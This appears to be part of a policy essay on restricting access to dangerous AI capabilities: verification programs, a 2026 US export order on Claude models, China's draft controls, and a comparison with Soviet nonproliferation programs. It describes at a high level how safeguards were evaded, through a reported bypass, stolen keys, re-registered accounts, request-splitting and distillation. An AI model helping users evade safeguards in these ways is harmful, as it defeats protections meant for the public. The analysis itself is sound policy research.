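Anthropic does not approve customers just because they are who they say they are. In an October version of the page for its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company wrote that it also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities or a government could compel access to them. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This caution would presumably have counted against the Emirati company that hired former American intelligence staff.

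After approval, Anthropic monitors use and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Customers must generally let it keep their data for this purpose, though some organizations are exempt. But Anthropic asks organizations to attest to many of their own security measures. In the upper tiers, these include background checks on staff. The Department of Energy also relied on participants' declarations when it counted weapons scientists, and auditors later found many teams that broke its rules.

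### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. At the end of May it launched a program that pays for vetted developers to use the model to build defenses against disease outbreaks. It also opened the model to selected US and allied government bodies. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists the first users, including a company that screens DNA orders, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and an international coalition that develops vaccines. Qualified applicants can be from any country.

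OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the vetting for the June version. Organizations must show that they do legitimate research with a public benefit, have proper safety oversight, and can control which staff use the model. OpenAI also verifies the business behind every non-government application.

OpenAI trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and treats customer vetting as the main safeguard. The model should still refuse openly malicious requests, but no automated monitor blocks unsafe answers as the model writes them. OpenAI looks for misuse afterward, using classifiers, account information and sometimes specialist reviewers. It can then end the customer's access but can't retract the answer, so the arrangement depends on approving the right customers in the first place.

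This was probably less risky than it sounds, because GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was only a little more capable than the ordinary model, GPT-5.5. The two scored within five points of each other on eight of the ten tests OpenAI reported. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 led by 53 percent to 44 on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures that draw on tacit knowledge, but was slightly behind on virology troubleshooting. Much of what a vetted biologist gained was answers to questions that the ordinary model would refuse.

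### The case for asking who is asking

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, explains why even a better text filter will refuse some legitimate users and answer some dangerous ones. The same question can be harmless or harmful depending on who asks it and why, which the text alone does not reveal. A filter can check the conversation for clues about purpose, but users can fake them. An attacker can also split a harmful request into several ordinary-looking questions, each of which the filter allows.

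Wybitul proposes that providers sort answers into categories by subject and risk, and decide what a customer must prove to see each category. Basic knowledge would stay open to everyone. Riskier material would require an identity check, and the riskiest would require a professional credential such as a biosafety certificate. When the model started to produce an answer in a restricted category, the system would check the customer's credentials, then answer, ask for verification or refuse.

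Wybitul gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher, a student revising for an exam and someone with bad intentions might all send it, and a text filter has to treat them alike. Wybitul's illustrative categories put the question at the highest level, so the system answers the researcher, who has a biosafety certificate, and refuses the other two, who don't. Since immunology textbooks cover the subject, the refusal delays the student and barely hinders the person with bad intentions. American export controls exempt published knowledge partly for this reason.

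The example undermines the categories but not the principle. Identity checks are most useful when the model can do something a library cannot, such as confirming that an attacker could break into a particular hospital's software.

The proposal is also easier to defend when providers use verification to answer questions they would otherwise refuse, rather than to restrict more answers. Asking for verification only in those cases gives legitimate customers another option without taking anything away, as long as providers do not start refusing more questions because verification makes refusal less awkward.

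### Cost, privacy and exclusion

Commercial identity checks cost less than $2 per person, and Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. The share of people affected would be larger. If such questions were spread evenly, someone who asked 100 questions would meet the check at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9915^100 ≈ 57 percent.

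The real share would be much lower because biologists ask most of these questions, but for them the check would be routine.

Examining what an organization does takes far more work than checking a passport. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and the company sets no target for Specialized Access.

Privacy is a harder objection, because the system works by linking a customer's real name to a record of their questions. Those records could reveal a company's unreleased drug or a bank's weak points, and a thief or a government might want them. Wybitul recommends logging methods that protect privacy, and Anthropic plans to let some organizations keep the data on systems they control. But a provider needs records to investigate a customer who passes the initial check and then misuses the model, so the method requires some loss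 of privacy.

The rules also favor established institutions. An independent security researcher, however skilled, can get Defense Access but neither of the higher tiers. A biologist in a country with no recognized biosafety certificate might have no way to qualify. Wybitul suggests manual approval for such cases, which would help but bring back the expense that automated checks avoid.

False credentials are the remaining objection, and there is now a good deal of evidence about them.

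### What bans accomplished

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes the most notable misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found no misuse of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos families, apart from one case of copying. This is mildly encouraging about the restrictions, but Fable had been on sale only since June, few people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it noticed.

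Criminals who broke into several companies stole keys that give software access to an AI model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Verifying the key's owner would not have stopped them, because they were using a legitimate customer's account. If verification had led to the owner being approved for advanced hacking work, the stolen key would have been more valuable. Anthropic now makes customers in its verification program replace such keys at least every seven days, and is phasing them out.

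The report also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on viruses or toxins that could serve either medical or military purposes. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries and did not claim that anyone meant harm.

In one case a classifier blocked a grant application for work that could make a virus more dangerous. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military affiliations, in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform also started using a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse, and a ban by one provider does limited good if another will answer.

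The filters did better against a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. They confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, which by the company's estimate gave mainly clerical help. In two cases involving toxins, however, the work went largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop beginners making known weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic said it banned them because they were in unsupported countries, which is much easier to establish than what somebody intends to do with a toxin.

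Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. The cases support its view that filters are not enough, but they give less support to trusted-user programs, because several of these people worked in credible or state-backed research settings. An affiliation check could confirm that a virologist works at a certain institute, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust the institute. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Excluding whole institutions would therefore stop a lot of harmless work.

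### Copying a model through false accounts

The largest known evasion of screening was by companies that wanted to copy the model itself. In distillation, engineers train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

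The copying continued after the bans. By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese developers, and its figures for the five largest add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these between May and July. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. The 190 million total is almost twelve times February's, but the periods differ and Anthropic had improved its detection, so copying may not have grown by that much.

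The figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls against China. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records and payment patterns, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. That makes copying on a very large scale credible. It is less certain how much the copying improved these developers' models, since they also have capable engineers and their own data.

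Stronger safeguards made some difference. Zhipu, one of the seven, tried to extract Fable's hacking ability and gave up when the safeguards interfered. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, because its staff thought those were less protected.

Anthropic says its research found that a copy of a model can pick up dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mention either, because general reasoning applies to both. The copy lacks the original's safeguards, and its owner decides whether to add new ones.

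These campaigns are also weak evidence of how well a provider would spot one person seeking help with a weapon. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. Software can detect thousands of accounts asking similar things at that rate. Someone who needs advice on a single problem might ask 20 questions in a week and look like any other customer.

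### Leaving knowledge out

A government can keep a scientist from learning something, but it cannot remove what the scientist already knows. Developers have more options with a model. They can filter dangerous material out of its training text, though they then have to train a second model with that material included if they want one for vetted biologists. They can also try to make a finished model unlearn a subject, but this often hides the knowledge without removing it.

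Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a third method, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. The researchers add a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. The model learns from ordinary text in the usual way. When it trains on a virology paper, it still uses its general part, but the researchers freeze that part so that only the virology module changes. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in that module, which the researchers can later delete or leave in place for a trusted laboratory. With four modules, each on or off, one round of training gives 16 versions of the model.

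The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module removed knowledge of the subject about as well as never training on it, and the model was no worse at other things. Retraining on a small amount of the missing material restored the knowledge no more easily than in a model trained on filtered text, whereas a model that had only unlearned the subject recovered it easily. The method worked in models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

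This is promising, but Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model or tested it on models as large as its leading ones. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether someone could use them to do harm. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with ordinary science to separate. A capable model without a virology module could presumably still learn from papers a user gave it.

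### Weights that nobody can recall

None of these checks on customers works for an open-weight model. The developer can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. A downloaded model keeps working as before, whereas a weapons scientist who has gone abroad can change their mind, retire or lose touch with the field.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Distillation may shorten this gap, because several developers that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude also publish their models' weights.

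Restricting a closed model therefore mostly delays misuse, and the value of that delay depends on the danger. In hacking, a few months can be valuable because software updates can fix flaws in that time, and attackers can't exploit a flaw on a computer that has the fix. In biology, defenses such as vaccines, detection systems and better-protected buildings take far longer than a few months to put in place. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it would give longer-lasting protection, because it would not depend on monitoring users. A determined user could still try to teach the model the missing material, but would first have to find it and know enough to recognize it.

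## Export controls applied to AI models in 2026

A provider can withdraw a model in an evening if it runs only on the provider's computers, but not once people have downloaded it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without an export licence. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular advanced model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order is also the most direct attempt so far to apply the rules on know-how to AI.

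### Three days on sale

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. They were two versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5, sold to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, given to a few Project Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that, according to a person close to the company, the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. That approval had no formal standing. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

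The government then learned of the bypass Amazon's researchers had found to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. By midnight nobody could use either model, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### A letter to one company

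Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect at once, and competitors and the public may not learn what is in them, whereas most export controls are published lists that any company can look up. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a website on national security law.

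*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 law that lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is a rule that lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Although this rule is tied to named countries, Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent.

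It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those computers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that authority now.

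The government could have argued that the model's answers contain controlled technology, but the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter named no such item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter was aimed at the models rather than at any particular answer, and that the bureau has said potential access to information is not a release. By contrast, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls before the end of the month, leaving little for the court to decide.

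### Why a rule about foreigners cut off everyone

Under the ordinary deemed-export rules, a university checks a student's citizenship before the student joins a project. By contrast, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to what it described as hundreds of millions of people, and it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

Many requests reach a model through other software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents, which send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. An American company might hold the account while an Indian engineer on its staff triggers the request. To comply with the letter without a shutdown, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationalities of its customers and their employees.

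Even an accurate nationality check would have left many violations. Suppose 100 million people had access and half were foreign nationals. A check that was right 99 percent of the time would still let in 500,000 foreigners and lock out 500,000 Americans. These numbers are invented, but the true number of users was probably not much smaller. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so Anthropic's only safe response that evening was to switch everything off.

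More time would have let honest users show a passport, but it would have done less to stop a foreign intelligence service, which can rent or steal an American identity. A nationality rule mostly keeps out foreigners who tell the truth about where they are from. Anthropic later reported that Alibaba used thousands of false accounts to reach Claude between May and July, a period that includes the whole episode.

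The order also denied access to foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, although the Commerce Department had exempted foreign engineers inside the United States from its 2022 chip rules. The government has not publicly explained why it treated the people who build AI models differently.

### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Mayer Brown thought this concern had a factual basis, given public information about the models' hacking ability, and Anthropic had kept an earlier Mythos model from general release for similar reasons. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the administration also held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the bypass.

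Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. The company argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

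Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published eighteen days later, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. But every model that Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Several less capable models also found all the flaws listed in Amazon's report.

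Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the evidence on the bypass favors the company. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government has published nothing that contradicts this.

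The government may still have acted reasonably on June 12. Amazon's researchers got only minor results from a bypass, but that is weak evidence about what somebody else could get from it, and Anthropic itself expected that people would eventually find bypasses that unlock nearly everything. An official who had just heard about the report and could not judge how far the method went had some reason to stop access first and test afterward. This would justify pausing Fable 5 for a few days. It is harder to see how it justified cutting off Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and only a small group of selected users.

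Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. There is no public evidence that this dispute influenced the June order, but the way the government made the decision makes it hard to rule out.

### No outside review

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Departments of State, Defense and Energy had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic the way they review licence applications, and that the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau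 had done its own analysis, he referred her to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Members of both parties were unhappy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

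The best argument for skipping the review is that a dangerous model stays available while four departments confer. That is a reason to review the order afterward, but nobody has described such a review. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The auditors who studied deemed exports could at least examine applications and licence conditions. In this case, the government did not publish the one letter, and no outsider has seen the assessment.

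### How the controls came off

In a second letter, sent on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of named organizations and their foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. The export controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense, even if the problem was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, if the government trusted a short list of known customers more than it trusted any filter. The list also removed most of the nationality problem. A foreign engineer could now use Mythos 5, but only if their employer was on the list, so Anthropic only had to know which organization it was dealing with, which a provider can check.

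On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, though the classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, fast warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

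One promised change that might prevent a repeat is a common scale for how serious a bypass is, which Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting. The draft criteria are how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same things without it. If both sides had accepted such a scale in early June, they would at least have been arguing over the same criteria.

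### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI also limited access to a new model, at the government's request. On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It agreed to the limit as a temporary step but did not want government approval of customers to become "the long-term default".

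No known order compelled OpenAI, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products in one evening, and its chief executive had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier. Kessler drew the connection explicitly in July, telling Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

Restricting a model before release is much easier than withdrawing it afterward. Officials had to consider about 20 customers instead of hundreds of millions of people, and no business depended on Sol yet. But the arrangement gave the government a say in which companies got a valuable tool before their competitors. OpenAI did not name the companies it chose.

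### What 18 days can tell us about effectiveness

The June episode is good evidence that a government can stop access to a hosted model worldwide within hours. Nothing in the older record of controls on know-how worked nearly as fast. For example, Australian police arrested Daniel Duggan ten years after he allegedly finished training Chinese pilots. R Street, a think tank that criticized the order, argues that export controls can only work where there is a physical chokepoint. In June, the provider's servers were such a chokepoint, at least for switching a model off.

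Nobody has tested whether a nationality rule can keep foreigners away from a model. Anthropic blocked Americans too, so the episode doesn't show how many foreign users would have got past a ban that applied only to them.

It is also impossible to say whether the order prevented any harm. That depends on a difference:

harm prevented = misuse with Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available − misuse with only other models available.

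Nobody measured either term. The models had been available for only three days, too short a time to estimate how much misuse there would have been, and no public report describes a foreign intelligence service using them. Attackers could still use other models throughout. In Anthropic's tests, the difference between these models and the others was close to zero for the technique Amazon reported, though it could have been large for a more powerful bypass that nobody had yet found. The order also meant that organizations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost it for two weeks.

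The letter most clearly affected Anthropic, which fixed the reported weakness and made its promises while its products were off the market. It may also have made OpenAI more cautious. But Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and the executive order had already asked companies to cooperate, so some of this would probably have happened without the letter. A single case also cannot show how a less cooperative company would behave, and a foreign developer might have ignored the order.

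### From model weights to rented chips

The government had earlier planned to control model weights, which are easier to define. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced models to the export control list. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule covered copies of the model, much as older rules cover blueprints, but not the answers the model gives customers, so it would not have given Lutnick what he wanted in June 2026.

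The rule was never tested, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not be enforced. The bureau formally deleted the control on weights in November 2026, in a later rule that mostly concerned chips.

That newer rule, which took effect on November 19, closes a gap in the chip controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in a data center abroad, and the bureau's earlier opinions allowed this. Now anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a subsidiary counts as Chinese if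 its ultimate parent is, and that linked data centers count together. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

The bureau put a condition on the chips, which are physical goods it already controls, rather than declaring remote access to be an export. This is a more cautious legal approach than the June letter, in which Commerce simply treated access to a model as something it could license. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the bureau's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

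The rule should also be easier to apply. A data center has far fewer customers than a chat application, the customers that matter are large, and a company's headquarters is easier to determine than the nationality of everyone who works there. Chinese companies can still try to conceal their identity by using intermediaries, and it is much too early to have evidence on whether they do. The rule also has a narrower purpose. It may slow Chinese companies that want to train their own models, but it does not restrict who can query an American one.

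### China's draft

China is moving in nearly the opposite direction from the June order. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), published on October 16, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Fourteen would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence, according to MOFCOM's answers to reporters in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The bans would cover AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence.

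Part of China's draft sets limits based on a model's training data or size rather than on how people use it. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported that China would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. A parameter count is easy to check, but it is a rough guide to danger because developers keep making smaller models more capable.

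The draft covers moving a model abroad, for example by installing it on a foreign company's servers. It does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, even when the underlying model is controlled, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry justified the controls partly by the danger of malicious software, yet a foreign criminal could still ask a Chinese model online to write some, and only the provider's safeguards could prevent this. The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy, because it lets Chinese companies sell to the world while the government monitors who gets the technology itself. Chinese officials may still go further, as Reuters reported in July that they had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

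The controls would exempt technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, just as American rules exempt published research. The ministry also promised nearly automatic licences for new open-source releases, though presumably not for the banned technologies.

Public comments closed on November 15. In the meantime, Chinese companies have had to register before they transfer any of the listed technologies or license them for use abroad. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22 and were free to publish models that the Chinese government could no longer control once they were released.

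## Which mechanisms carry over to AI

Nothing in the Soviet case is quite like a published model that no government can recall. Other parts of the two problems do look alike, and people who want to restrict dangerous AI often call their goal nonproliferation, the word governments use for stopping the spread of weapons. To borrow the methods as well as the word, they need an argument from analogy with three premises:

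1. Some step in the sale of weapons expertise kept damaging sales rare.
2. The programs and controls of the 1990s acted on that step.
3. The same step limits what people can do with AI models.

### Where the analogy breaks

Something probably kept damaging sales of expertise rare, since nobody knows of a country that built a bomb with hired Soviet scientists. It could have been the scientists' reluctance to sell, the risk of getting caught, the small number of buyers, or the difficulty of putting the expertise to use.

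It is much harder to show that the programs affected the step that mattered. The grants targeted scientists' willingness to sell their expertise, but 12 percent of grant holders would still consider working in a country like Iran. Even if every senior weapons scientist had held a grant, that share would have come to thousands of people, so a buyer who needed only a few would still have had enough candidates. The histories suggest that buyers' difficulty absorbing the expertise did much to limit the spread of weapons, and the grants could do little to affect that.

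With AI, the seller's willingness is rarely an obstacle, because providers sell to nearly anyone with a payment card, and a buyer can find one in a minute. The provider's safeguards and customer checks still limit access to a closed model, and people who want a physical weapon are still limited by their ability to understand and apply the answers. We therefore can't assume that whatever worked on scientists will work on AI, but a particular mechanism can still carry over if it acts on one of these remaining limits.

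### Scientists and models compared

| | Weapons scientist | Model on a provider's computers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers | Tens of thousands, each with part of the knowledge | A few leading companies, plus resellers | Several developers, then anyone with a copy |
| Motive to sell | Money, standing, a wish to stay in the field | Revenue from ordinary customers | Market share, prestige or a belief in openness |
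| Copying | Years of working side by side | Only the provider can copy the weights, though others can imitate the model | Free and exact |
| Visibility of a sale | Usually none | The provider sees every request | None after the download |
| Withdrawing access | An arrest, or the scientist's own change of mind | Within hours | Impossible |

In nearly every respect, a closed model is easier to control than a scientist. AI companies advertise, so the sellers are easy to identify. The American programs never had a reliable list of scientists selling their expertise, and even emigration was hard to follow. A Pentagon adviser quoted in Issues in Science and Technology said that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the main Soviet biological weapons organization, had left the former Soviet Union, but nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern.

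Visibility differs just as much. Governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators used to uncover weapons programs by piecing together evidence from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic points out that an AI provider can now notice such work in its own records, and describes six cases from the past year that involved conventional weapons or the intelligence and purchasing behind them.

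Withdrawing access still does not take back what a user has learned or built. One of the six cases was a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write software for guided rockets. By the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude.

Publishing a model's weights reverses most of these advantages, and open-weight models compete directly with the closed models that can be controlled. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, describes closed American models as facing cheaper rivals from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot that customers can run and adapt themselves. A customer who finds a closed provider's checks annoying, for good or bad reasons, can switch to one of these rivals.

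### Paying sellers

If the grants worked, they gave poor scientists less reason to sell their expertise. The leading AI providers are not poor, and they sell a general service to millions of people, a few of whom misuse it, rather than choosing to sell weapons advice. Paying a provider would not change which customers get past its filters.

Payment makes more sense for developers of open-weight models, because they make a deliberate choice that a government could influence. A government could pay them to remove dangerous material before training, or fund a safer competitor. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, partly because most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. Doing so could make the models most people use safer. But someone who wants a dangerous model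 can still download one from another developer, so a subsidy may achieve very little even if it persuades nine developers out of ten.

### One seller out of ten, or five out of five

Ball and Gerber's survey rates show why the number of sellers a buyer needs matters so much. About 25 percent of scientists without Western grants would consider working in a country such as Iran, against 12 percent of grant holders. Assume that the grants caused the whole difference, that scientists decide independently, and that every willing scientist makes a sale. (The last assumption is plainly false, as Domaradskij's unanswered offer to the Chinese embassy shows.)

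A buyer who can approach ten scientists and needs only one of them succeeds with a probability of

- 1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94 percent without grants
- 1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 72 percent with grants.

Now suppose the buyer needs five particular specialists, and the project fails if any of them refuses. The probability that all five agree is

- 0.25^5, or about 1 in 1,000, without grants
- 0.12^5, or about 1 in 40,000, with grants.

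The grants have the same effect on each person in both cases, but they reduce the buyer's chances by only about a quarter when any one seller is enough, and by a factor of about 39 when all five must agree.

The 39-fold figure is optimistic because colleagues influence each other. The missile experts from Miass boarded their plane as a group. If five specialists always made the same choice, the chance of recruiting all five would fall only from 25 to 12 percent.

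A model that covers many specialties looks much more like the case where one seller is enough. The group in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code. The group had replaced a small team of engineers, any of whom might have refused, with copies of one product. Anthropic also found individuals running hacking campaigns against several victims. A year earlier, those campaigns would have required many skilled operators.

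Users can also choose among several models. If each of ten providers cut the chance that its safeguards fail from 25 to 12 percent, a user who tried them all would still get past at least one provider's safeguards 72 percent of the time. If nine providers' safeguards never failed but the tenth provider published a model without working safeguards, the user would succeed every time.

Providers can restore some of the protection by unlocking subjects separately, as Anthropic does when it loosens the hacking safeguards for a vetted customer but leaves the biology ones in place. Someone who needed both would have to pass two reviews, although a single bypass might defeat both sets of filters. A biological weapon also still requires people with hands-on skills at several stages, and each of them can refuse, make mistakes or talk. So a model almost completely removes the need for several people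 to agree to take part in hacking, but only partly removes it in biology.

### Alternative work

Redirection programs tried to fill scientists' time with civilian work. They only partly succeeded, since many grant holders spent 50 days a year or less on their projects. The approach does not carry over to AI, because a provider can run as many copies of a model as it has computers for, and giving some copies harmless tasks does not keep others from doing harmful ones.

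The nearest equivalent in AI is steering dangerous capabilities toward defense, as Anthropic does with Project Glasswing and OpenAI does with its biodefense program. This is worth doing, but it strengthens potential victims without reducing the supply of expertise. It also shares a drawback with the grants, because a scientist who keeps doing research stays useful to a buyer. Similarly, a model trained to find flaws for defenders could also find them for attackers.

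The programs' experience with defense conversion suggests another risk. According to the Arms Control Association, US government agencies provided more than 90 percent of the money for the Moscow center's main job-creation effort, and most of those agencies wanted short research contracts. A defensive AI program could also drift from its purpose if its managers reported how many organizations had joined or how many flaws they had found, when what matters is how many flaws were fixed.

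### Regular contact

The grants gave American officials information they could not easily have obtained otherwise. Managers of Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention came to defend joint research partly because it helped the United States understand the state of the Russian nuclear complex. This benefit did not depend on whether the grants changed any scientist's mind about selling expertise.

Auditing carries over to closed models better than anything else the grant programs did. Auditors had no right to ask how a scientist spent the rest of the year, whereas a provider can read what its customers ask on any day. But a provider sees only the part of a project that goes through its own service. The actors in Anthropic's weapons-development cases split their projects across many sessions to hide the purpose, and one of them also ran a model on an internal network, which Anthropic could not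 see. In another case, a buyer for Russian defense customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked ordinary.

Contact can also go wrong when it looks like spying, as uncoordinated American visits did in Russia. Customers may likewise suspect an AI provider of spying if it stores their questions.

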